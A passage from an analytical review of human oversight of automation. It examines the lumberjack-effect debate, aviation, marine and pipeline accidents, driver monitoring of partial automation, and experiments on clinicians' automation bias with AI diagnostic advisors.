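The most serious problem is that the plant failed while the aid kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns automation that stops helping or gives wrong advice, and the procedure system never gave a crew a wrong instruction. A better aid might well help people deal with a broken valve, much as a working autopilot seemed to help the pilots in the study Bainbridge cited.

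They also objected that Jamieson and Skraaning had not measured routine performance. The predicted trade-off is between routine performance and performance during failures, so an experiment that measures only performance during failures tests only half of the prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning had acknowledged this gap in their article.

The measure of awareness was another problem. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues argued that this method partly tests general knowledge of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

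They thought the operators' own ratings deserved more weight, because the questions were directly about being out of the loop and the answers agreed with the prediction. Self-ratings are a poor guide to performance, but experienced operators may notice that they have less spare capacity before their performance suffers.

Finally, the experiment had only eight crews. With eight, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. An experiment of this size could easily miss a moderate effect that would matter in a real plant.

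### What counts as a failure of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). After adding data from two more scenarios, they again found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or performance (p = 0.70). They estimated the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%. Power depends on the assumed effect size, so this makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. They also accused their critics of a double standard, because the meta-analysis had also counted indirect measures of awareness. The criticism is fair, but relying on indirect measures weakens the evidence on both sides.

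In 2024 the two researchers responded to the objection that the aid had not failed. They argued that experimenters had defined automation failure too narrowly, usually as a machine that suddenly stops working for no apparent reason. They proposed two further types. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but act on bad data, such as from a faulty sensor, or meet conditions its designers did not plan for. In a breakdown of interaction, the automation has hidden modes or misleads its users. A review of driving research, one of fifteen commentaries on their proposal, found only two studies that tested a systemic failure.

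The stuck valve could count as a failure of automation on this broader view. Because the valve had not closed, the conditions for the next step of the procedure were not met, so the system could not go on and had stopped helping the crew, whatever the cause. This is a good answer to the claim that the experiment involved no loss of support, but it doesn't cover a system that carries on and gives wrong instructions. A person who has to override an advisor faces that harder case, because they get no sign that the help has ended.

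The argument about the original experiment also continued. Endsley objected that the awareness measure was unvalidated, that the sample was small, and that the operators did not have to juggle several tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that their crews had been monitoring the plant and diagnosing several problems at once. They also pointed out that Endsley was mistaken to cite overlapping confidence intervals, because when the same people work in every condition, the intervals can overlap even though the difference is significant. Their evidence for the awareness measure was indirect at best. They had designed it as a cheap replacement for an eye-tracking method whose results correlated moderately with those of an established questionnaire.

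One commentator, a psychologist who runs experiments on simulated air traffic control, suggested using Bayes factors to resolve the argument about null results. A conventional significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't measure the evidence that there is none. A Bayes factor measures that evidence because it shows how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. On the scale the commentator used, a factor above 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong.

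Jamieson and Skraaning were wary of Bayesian analysis because its result depends on prior assumptions. If the lumberjack effect predicts that crews with the most automation will take twice as long to block the valve, eight crews who show no slowing would be substantial evidence against it, but they would be almost no evidence either way if it predicts a 5% delay. A Bayesian analysis would at least require both sides to state how large an effect they expect, which neither has done clearly.

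The same commentator noted that people usually miss the first failure and do better on later ones. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews met a stuck valve in every scenario, so by the fourth they had good reason to look for one. The researchers say the solution was still far from obvious and some crews never found it. Even so, the experiment poorly simulated a fault that appears once in ten years.

Jamieson and Skraaning are right that nobody has convincingly shown the lumberjack effect in expert crews, and designers should not treat the student experiments as proof that it occurs there. But their results don't justify dismissing the effect, because no crew in their experiment received a wrong instruction from the aid. To test how crews respond to one, researchers would have to measure routine work first, have the aid recommend one wrong step without warning, and ask the operators about the current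 state of the plant. They would also need far more than eight crews, since each crew can be surprised only once.

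## Accident investigations and systems in everyday service

Unlike a simulator test, a real accident usually takes the crew by surprise, and recorders often let investigators reconstruct the crew's actions second by second. In a 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, Barry Strauch matched accidents to her argument. They show how such failures happen, though not how often, and some fit her argument less well when examined in detail.

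### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to French investigators. The autopilot switched itself off, followed by the automatic throttle, and the flight controls changed to a mode that no longer protects the aircraft against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

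The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up abruptly within seconds of taking over. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and reached about 38,000 feet. The stall warning began to sound continuously 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. By then the left airspeed display was working again, after 29 seconds of false readings. The captain returned about a minute and a half into the emergency, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, but none of the three pilots identified the stall.

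The accident fits Bainbridge's point that people who must take over suddenly have to act on minimal information, and the cockpit displays made the job harder. The computers had rejected the airspeed measurements but displayed only the consequences, such as the loss of the automatic throttle. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which may have led the pilots to think the danger was flying too fast. An alarm other than the stall warning sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The flight director's steering cues disappeared and came back, and they indicated a slight nose-up correction when the continuous stall warning began.

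The stall warning then became misleading. Its designers had made it fall silent when the measured speed was too low to be considered valid. When the copilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. The autopilot's failure was obvious, as Bainbridge wanted, but the pilots got no clear indication of its cause.

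The case is weaker evidence that skills fade, because the copilots had never acquired much of the skill they lacked. Both had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at low altitude and with the warning expected. They had no practical training in flying by hand at cruising altitude, where the autopilot normally flies. The accident is also weak evidence about the half-hour limit on vigilance, since the copilots had been discussing the weather and had changed course about two minutes earlier.

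The investigators also compared 17 other events in which crews faced similar conditions. Those crews found the situation hard to analyse too. They rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what was happening. Some put the aircraft's attitude and thrust first. A crew could evidently get through the problem without diagnosing it, provided they kept the aircraft steady.

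The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities knew about earlier losses of airspeed, but they considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and the aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths. They did not notice how often crews failed to use the procedure. When a safety barrier depends on a person, a successful outcome can hide its weakness.

Another airliner accident shows how hard it can be to find an independent check. In October 1996 a Boeing 757 took off from Lima with tape that maintenance staff had left over its static pressure sensors. The pilots saw false speeds and altitudes and received warnings that they were flying both too fast and too slowly. They relied on the altitude that an air traffic controller read out to them, without realising that the controller's figure came from their own aircraft. After about 30 minutes they flew into the sea. A reviewer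 could make the same mistake by checking an advisor against a record that the advisor's own data produced.

### The China Airlines 747

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, northwest of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot hid how serious the problem was becoming. With less thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll that way. A pilot would correct mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot couldn't use it, so it held the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

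The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, so he couldn't feel this. He left the autopilot engaged for three minutes and 40 seconds and became increasingly absorbed in the falling airspeed. When he disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, the aircraft had already banked more than 45 degrees to the right. It rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet. The pilots were disoriented in cloud and believed their attitude displays had failed. They regained control only after leaving the cloud at about 11,000 feet and seeing the horizon. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

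This illustrates Bainbridge's point that a controller can compensate for a fault until it reaches the limit of its control, and shows how little a person who steps in at that point can do. The investigators concluded that the captain would probably have been more alert to the uneven forces if he had been flying by hand.

The captain also didn't follow the procedure in his training manual, which was to correct with the rudder, disconnect the autopilot and trim the aircraft before engaging it again. He had handled engine failures successfully on 11 simulator flights during his initial training, and the display that showed the bank was beside the airspeed indicator he was watching. The NTSB therefore gave his preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor the instruments as the probable cause, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. However, neither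 China Airlines nor the major US airlines the NTSB surveyed trained pilots of these aircraft to recover from unusual attitudes in the simulator, so the captain's airline had not made him practise the skill he needed once the aircraft had rolled over.

Strauch also uses the accident to illustrate how monitoring deteriorates over long periods, but the official findings don't support that. The investigators looked specifically for effects of boredom, monotony and fatigue. They judged that the captain, who had recently returned from a five-hour break, had been alert to the situation as it developed, even though it was after two in the morning in Taiwan. Strauch also says that the autopilot sounded an alert and disconnected itself when it reached its limit, whereas the investigators found that the captain disconnected it. The discrepancy matters because an autopilot that warns the crew when it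 reaches its limit presents a different problem from one that keeps compensating without warning until someone disconnects it.

The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights earlier that week, and both crews dealt with it and continued to their destinations. These two logbook entries suggest that an autopilot and a failed engine were not enough to cause the upset.

### The cruise ship and the pipeline

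Strauch describes an accident on a cruise ship with an integrated navigation system, which steered the ship using settings the officers chose. The captain and his deputy entered the wrong sea state. When the ship began to wander, they raised the limit on how sharply it could turn, partly to silence the alarms, which made the wandering worse. About 17 minutes after engaging the system, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

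Within minutes the turns became much larger. The second mate, who did not know about the settings, switched off the system and steered by hand. His corrections made the ship swing further each time, until it leaned 24 degrees. The captain and his deputy ran back and steadied the ship. The accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

Few accidents match Bainbridge's operator who takes over and sets the process swinging more closely. But the second mate had just arrived, so he had not lost track of the ship through hours of watching a machine. His superiors had left him with a problem they hadn't solved and settings he didn't know about, and a better handover might have prevented the accident without any change to the automation. The navigation system was steering according to its settings, so it had not failed in the usual sense. The investigators blamed those settings, high speed in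 fairly shallow water, the officers' failure to steady the ship before leaving, and poor training in the system.

In July 2010 an oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 800,000 gallons. Alarms sounded almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton, Canada. The operators attributed them to column separation, a gap in the flow of oil that can form where a pipeline rises and falls. The remedy for such a gap is to pump harder, so they started the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, which pushed more oil out through the hole. They learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, when someone at the site told them. The cleanup cost more than $1 billion.

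The operators had called in their supervisors, as Bainbridge says designers expect them to. She had warned that supervisors who don't keep up the relevant knowledge can't take over either. The supervisors accepted the wrong diagnosis, and a second reviewer who starts from the first one's conclusion adds little protection. Strauch reports that a subordinate became the team's leader in practice because he had an explanation to offer.

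The pipeline case is awkward for Bainbridge's argument in another way. She thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time, and these operators had most of a day. They could also have stopped pumping until someone had inspected the line. The alarms were consistent with two very different faults, and once the team had settled on one, further alarms seemed to confirm it. This was a bigger obstacle than lack of time. No comparison shows whether operators with more manual experience would have read the alarms correctly. The operators most needed evidence from outside the control room, like the catheter that Adam Hart saw at the bedside, but they were hundreds of miles from the leak.

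### False alarms, hidden weaknesses and a count of 26 cases

Some accidents involve automation but have little to do with operators losing the ability to take over. Strauch cites a 1987 US passenger train accident that killed 16 people. Investigators traced it partly to operators who had silenced a warning device, as people sometimes do when alarms are frequent and usually false. A quieter device that operators trusted might have prevented that, whereas practice at manual control wouldn't have.

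In 1994 a small airliner crashed on approach to Columbus, Ohio, after its captain let the speed fall too low. Strauch sees a new irony in this crash. The captain had failed his first examination as a first officer, partly because of trouble with instrument approaches, and later his first as a captain on that type of aircraft. He passed both on the second attempt. At another airline, only about 2% of pilots failed such examinations. The autopilot then flew his approaches, though he still had to control the speed. For at least 90 days before the crash, he had flown in clear weather, when he could look outside for help. On the Columbus approach, in cloud and light snow, he concentrated on the flight path and neglected the speed.

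Automation made this captain's weakness hard to see more than it eroded his skill. An automated advisor could also obscure a newly qualified doctor's weaknesses, because the doctor's decisions would look sound as long as the advice was good. The employer would discover those weaknesses only by testing the doctor without the advisor.

Individual accidents are easy to choose to suit an argument, so a longer list is useful. Gawron's 2019 review documents 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents. Endsley sorted them by the kind of trouble that people had, and by what contributed to it:

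| Type of problem or contributing factor | Share of the 26 cases |
|---|---|
| Crew were out of the loop or lacked situation awareness | 58% |
| Crew had difficulty directing the automation | 36% |
| Crew were confused about what the automation was doing | 27% |
| Complex automation did not behave as expected, or as the situation required | 61% |
| Somebody selected the wrong mode or disconnected a system by accident | 38% |
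| Wrong inputs made the automation act incorrectly | 8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a case can have several problems. The largest of the three kinds of trouble, found in 15 of the 26 cases, is closest to Bainbridge's argument. But the automation itself behaved unexpectedly or unsuitably in about 16 cases. Preventing a repeat would require looking at the design as well as the crew, and the design might be easier to change.

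Endsley used the list to answer Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubted that laboratory findings apply to experts. The list shows that experienced professionals can fall out of the loop, with serious results, but it doesn't show that they do so more often when the degree of automation is higher, which the lumberjack effect predicts. Testing that prediction would require knowing how many flights each kind of cockpit made and how many failures its crews handled well. The cases were also chosen because automation played a part in them, so the shares don't measure what proportion of all accidents automation causes.

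### Drivers who supervise the car

Most people who supervise an automatic controller today are drivers, rather than pilots or plant operators. Their cars can steer and control their own speed in some conditions. Engineers call this Level 2, or partial automation. The driver has to watch the road throughout and take over whenever necessary, and most drivers have had no special training for it.

*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. Each study compared partial automation with ordinary driving. To put different measurements on one scale, Vasta and Biondi divided each change by its standard deviation. On this scale, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. In the table below, a positive number means more of the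 behaviour with automation.

| Measure | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking away from the road or from other areas that matter for driving | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
| Doing something else, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Doing something else, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Doing something else, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

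Drivers looked away more when the car was driving itself, even excluding glances at the instrument panel, which a driver supervising the car might have good reason to check. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that unpublished studies had distorted this result, though they did find signs of this in the results for workload and side tasks.

The figure for side tasks comes mostly from three groups of simulator drivers, who can't be hurt if they look at a phone. On real roads the increase was small and not statistically significant. But an experimenter rode along in many of the studies, and people may put their phones away when someone is watching. A study that followed 19 drivers for up to a year found no overall increase in side tasks when automation was on, though the drivers were more likely to browse on their phones.

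Averages can also hide long glances away from the road. In a small road study by Gaspar and Carney, drivers spent no more time looking away on average with automation, but the longest glances occurred while it was on. US guidelines for in-car devices treat a glance of more than two seconds as a warning sign. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels over 60 metres in two seconds.

Measurements showed no clear difference in workload between supervising the automation and driving manually. Reaction-time tests suggested slightly more workload with automation, while drivers' own ratings suggested slightly less. When drivers had a side task in both conditions, they rated manual driving as clearly harder. Supervision may therefore feel easier mainly to drivers who take the opportunity to do something else.

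Experience seems to make drivers less attentive. In some of the studies, people who were used to partial automation did more side tasks with it on than newcomers. This may be complacency, or they may have learned correctly that they rarely have to intervene on a clear motorway. The studies didn't establish how much checking was needed. People who buy such cars and use the system often may also differ from those who don't.

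None of this measures whether drivers can take over. Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at takeovers, and a driver who glances at a screen for a second may still respond in time. Crash investigations provide more direct evidence. When the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 reported crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least hit less hard. These drivers had the skill to brake and usually had the time, but they mostly lacked attention. The crashes are therefore good evidence about the limits of monitoring but poor evidence about deskilling.

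The count has the same gap as the aviation files. It leaves out every case where a driver braked in time after the car missed something, and every crash the car prevented while its driver was distracted. We can't tell from 211 crashes whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous overall without knowing the distance driven with the system on and comparing these drivers with similar drivers on similar roads.

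### An organisation that switched its system off

In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an organisation that deliberately withdrew a system that had automated part of its knowledge work, then found that it had lost the skill to do that work. When a system is withdrawn on purpose, staff are not caught by surprise and don't have to react in seconds, so loss of situation awareness is unlikely to explain why they can't do the work.

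Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, cites their study to support the broader claim that removing a system does not restore the human ability it displaced. An organisation may have too few skilled people, nobody who remembers the unwritten parts of the job, or staff who no longer trust their own judgement. These problems would need different remedies. A refresher course might be enough for people who have only lost confidence, but it can't replace a colleague who has retired.

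The case extends Bainbridge's argument from the control room to the office, where many advisors now work. But it covers only one organisation, and researchers notice cases like this because withdrawing the software caused trouble, whereas an office that carried on as before would have had little to report.

Organisations seldom check whether automation has eroded their operators' skill. Amazon experimented with a recruiting tool between 2014 and 2017 and abandoned it after finding that it was biased against women. The press reported the bias, but as Frimpong points out, no independent account shows whether seeing the tool's scores for three years changed how recruiters judged candidates.

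### The accidents that did not happen

Accident files leave out two large groups of events: successful takeovers and human errors that automation prevented. The two earlier flights of the China Airlines 747 and the 17 events that investigators compared with Air France 447 are rare documented examples of the first group. They show what crews did differently, but they don't provide a success rate either, because crews don't report every incident and investigators chose the ones with enough information to study.

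The long-run safety record covers all flights, including uneventful ones. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted one accident for every 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 and one for every 810,000 in 2020–2024. In 2024 there were seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights. Airliners were already highly automated in 2011, so the recent improvement is weak evidence about the effect of introducing automation. The longer decline in accident rates since Bainbridge wrote, which Strauch described for the United States, covers more of the shift to automation.

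The accident rate can fall even if Bainbridge is right, because failures can become rarer faster than crews get worse at handling them. Most accidents also have other causes, so better engines, weather radar, training and terrain warnings can all reduce the total while pilots get worse at one particular task.

Whatever airline pilots have lost through automation has so far caused fewer accidents than everything that changed alongside it has prevented. Anyone arguing for less automation in the cockpit would have to show that the change would prevent more accidents than it caused, which can't be done with a list of failed takeovers.

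A rise in the share of accidents that involve a bad takeover does not prove that pilots have become worse at taking over. Suppose there are 100 accidents in one decade, and the crew takes over badly in 10 of them. In the next decade, better equipment halves the other 90, and crews again take over badly in 10 accidents. The share rises from 10% to 18% because there are fewer accidents of other kinds, although pilots are no worse than before.

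A hospital or an office cannot assume it will get the same result as the airlines. An airliner normally has two pilots, who regularly take simulator checks. When a crew fails, a public body may spend years finding out why, and the investigation of Air France 447 alone produced 41 safety recommendations. The airlines' record comes from automation combined with two-pilot crews, regular checks and investigations, and an organisation that buys only the automation has no comparable record to cite.

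## Experiments in which people work with AI advisors

Experiments can show what the same people would have done without the machine, which accident files rarely do. Some test how people respond to wrong advice, and others test how well they perform after the advisor is removed. Most of the recent experiments involve doctors, programmers or paid online participants, and in nearly all of them people use the advisor for no more than an hour or two.

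### From cockpit aids to mammograms

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick compared people who did a simulated flying task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more events that it failed to point out, and many followed its instructions when these were wrong and contradicted by their instruments. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) calls such misses omission errors and following wrong advice a commission error. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that experts show this bias too, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

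*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a much-cited experiment from 2023 in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25%, and very experienced ones 46%.

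The 60-point gap is the difference between the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones. It doesn't show how far wrong advice lowered their normal accuracy, because that depends on how they would have done alone. If they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly without help, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 30 points and right ones raised it by 30.

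A trial of doctors in Pakistan has the same limitation. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the doctors who got error-free recommendations, and they put the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, against 91%. Because the other three recommendations were sound, a wrong one probably lowered performance on its case by more than these averages suggest.

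The doctors given flawed advice may have done as well as they would have without any advice. The trial also can't show whether the course helped, because, as Sánchez points out, every doctor had taken it. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem.

### How much of the agreement is deference?

To measure how much a wrong suggestion changes people's decisions, researchers need to know how often those people would have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors from the Madrid health service each held 20 spoken consultations with virtual patients played by a language model. The cases were deliberately hard. In 140 of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses during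 the conversation. In the other 120, it ran in the background and its suggestions were hidden from the doctor.

The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations, or 38%. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the suggestion.

| | Doctor saw the suggestion | Suggestion stayed hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion was wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) | 16 points |
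| Suggestion was right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) | 18 points |

Doctors made the same mistake as the model 57% of the time when they saw its wrong advice and 40% of the time when the advice was hidden, presumably because a case that misleads the model often misleads a doctor too. Only the difference of about 16 percentage points can be attributed to deference. Without the hidden suggestions, the researchers might have reported that doctors followed 57% of the wrong advice. Even the smaller figure is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between doctors and between cases, Cusacovich and colleagues estimated the gap at 17 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37.

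Wrong suggestions swayed the doctors about as much as right ones. The doctors seem to have treated the suggestions as extra evidence without being able to tell which were bad. This was reasonable, since the suggestions were right more often than not, and it helped them overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 65% without. But an organisation that relies on these doctors as a safety barrier needs them to accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones, and the experiment gives little sign that they could.

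The assistant appeared to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8. Some of this pattern is probably due to chance. The researchers judged a case's difficulty by how well unaided doctors did on it, and on average only three doctors saw each case unaided. If those three happened to do badly, the case counted as hard and the doctors with the assistant looked good by comparison.

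The unaided doctors also weren't allowed to look anything up, which makes the assistant look more useful than it would be in normal practice. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant as one of its affiliations.

Other experiments suggest that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered their accuracy significantly below baseline. The review also reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to check.

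Omission errors may be just as serious. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. They typically detected 71% of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without prompts, but only 39% with them. The study is small, and the researchers had filled the test with cases that the AI got wrong, but it compares the same readers with and without help.

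People may defer in this way to any confident adviser. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A hospital that replaces its AI with a senior colleague's opinion may therefore still have much of the problem.

### Clinicians who overrode well

People sometimes do much better. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and 379 of the switches were right. They did not switch in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 of them.

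These figures put limits on how well the clinicians told good advice from bad. They followed 16 wrong recommendations and replaced 33 others with the right diagnosis, so the AI was wrong in at least 49 of the disagreements. In some of the other 71 refusals, the AI and the clinician may both have been wrong. However many of those there were, the clinicians refused at least 67% of the wrong recommendations and at most 16% of the right ones. Unlike the Madrid doctors, they clearly had some ability to tell the two apart.

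After seeing the AI's advice, the clinicians also corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's first diagnosis, so deference to the AI can't explain those changes.

One plausible reason for the better result is that the clinicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the advice, a sequence that other researchers have tested as a remedy. In the Madrid study, the assistant offered suggestions while the doctor was still asking questions. The tasks also differ. A clinician can check a diagnosis by looking at the ear again, but a doctor with an undiagnosed patient and no laboratory tests has less to check against.

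### What experience protects against

In the ear study, professors switched to the AI's answer in 66% of disagreements, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When they refused to switch, the professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, the senior residents in 14 of 30 and the junior residents in 8 of 48. The senior residents deferred more often than the professors but were right about as often when they refused. The junior residents refused about as often as the senior residents but were usually wrong when they did, so encouraging them to object more often could easily have made their diagnoses worse.

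*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found 13 studies that reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Wrong advice often lowered performance, but in some of the studies people agreed with it less often than with right advice, or felt less confident after following it. Experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice.

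Less experienced people may benefit the most from an AI advisor and also be the most exposed to its errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) reports that lists of possible diagnoses from a language model improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists in blood diseases. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased. A hospital would therefore have good reason to give an advisor to its junior staff, although they are the least able to tell when it is wrong.

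### Rejecting good advice

Experts can use AI advisors badly too, because they tend to reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) covers about 1,000 decisions on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, and kept a right diagnosis despite a wrong suggestion in only about 5%. Experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to abandon a right diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it, which is hard to explain as either deference or well-founded independence.

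Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find that people distrust and override algorithms they have heard are more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. In a radiology experiment summarised by Singh and colleagues, AI predictions did not improve performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In a trial described by Sánchez, 50 doctors worked through complicated written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

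People who can't tell good advice from bad will both follow machines too readily and ignore them too often. Suppose an advisor is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and a reviewer accepts 80% of its recommendations more or less at random. The reviewer will follow about 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations, which looks like severe automation bias, and reject about 180 of the 900 right ones, which looks like severe distrust.

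If a manager tells this reviewer to be more sceptical, the reviewer will follow fewer wrong recommendations but reject more right ones. If they now accept only 60% of recommendations, whether right or wrong, they follow 60 wrong ones and reject 360 right ones. The reviewer improves only if they get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. Employers therefore need experiments to report how often people reject right advice, as well as how often they follow wrong advice.

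### Do people check a more accurate advisor less?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that people handle an advisor's mistakes worse when the advisor is more accurate, but none of these trials tested this by randomly assigning people to advisors of different accuracy and comparing how they handled the same mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) comes closest. Participants classified samples of dark and light cells with the help of an AI that made mistakes on one type of sample. The researchers told one group that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another group that it was right 80% of the time, which is equivalent, and a third group nothing about its accuracy.

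In the first phase of the experiment, people who heard "20% wrong" misclassified 13% of the samples on which the AI made mistakes. Those who heard "80% correct" misclassified 20%, and those who heard nothing misclassified 29%. The warning did not noticeably affect performance when the AI was right. People's beliefs about an advisor's errors therefore seem to affect how readily they follow it. But this was an effect of wording, and it does not show how people would respond to a real increase in accuracy, such as from 90% to 99%.

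Older evidence gives the idea only modest support. In the 1993 experiment on monitoring gauges, the accuracy of a consistent system made no significant difference to how well people caught its failures. People who work with advisors may be just as slow to revise their trust. In line with this, *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from patients' outcomes when these contradicted an AI's suggestions. But the researchers hadn't told the physicians whether the AI had been validated, and think the physicians probably assumed it made no errors.

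Singh and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Bastani and Cachon in which motivating people to stay vigilant becomes prohibitively expensive as an AI becomes more reliable, so that a firm may even prefer a less reliable one. The rarer errors are, the longer it takes to find each one. If a check takes one minute and always exposes an error, a reviewer spends an average of 100 minutes per error found when the advisor is wrong once in 100 cases, and nearly 17 hours when it is wrong once in 1,000. A reviewer who then checks less is not necessarily careless, but the employer can no longer assume that someone is checking the AI's advice.

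Most of these trials, like the gauge experiment, count wrong decisions but don't measure how much people checked. To measure checking, researchers would have to record what people look at, as the eye-tracking study did, or which files they open before they decide.

### Advisors that are wrong too often

The AI was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's test cases, 38% of the Madrid consultations and half of the flawed set in Pakistan. As in the older laboratory experiments, a very good system would have made too few errors for the researchers to analyse.

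This could bias the results in either direction. People who meet a mistake every few cases may become suspicious, so the experiments may understate how readily they would follow a rare one. But participants also know that no patient will suffer, and may take less care than they would at work. The planted errors may also be more or less convincing than a real system's mistakes. The Madrid study is better in this respect because its mistakes came from a working product, although the researchers chose the cases for their difficulty.

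The Madrid and Pakistani trials both used versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes on the same cases, so the trials are a poor guide to how often a doctor today would receive wrong advice. They are a somewhat better guide to what happens when a doctor does receive it.

Some systems in everyday use have performed worse than the experimental ones. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation of a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. About 88% of its alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. People who work with such a system get a lot of practice disagreeing with it, so an experiment with a 30% error rate may overstate the accuracy of some products and understate that of others.

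A large Swedish trial shows how much the error rate matters. Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support for the readers. With AI, the readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Before the next screening, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Some readers may well have overlooked cancers that the AI failed to mark, as the British readers did in the eye-tracking study. If so, the additional cancers they found with its help more than made up for the ones they missed. The trial measured the results of screening as a whole, so it can't show how good the readers were at overruling the AI.

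### Learning a new skill with an assistant

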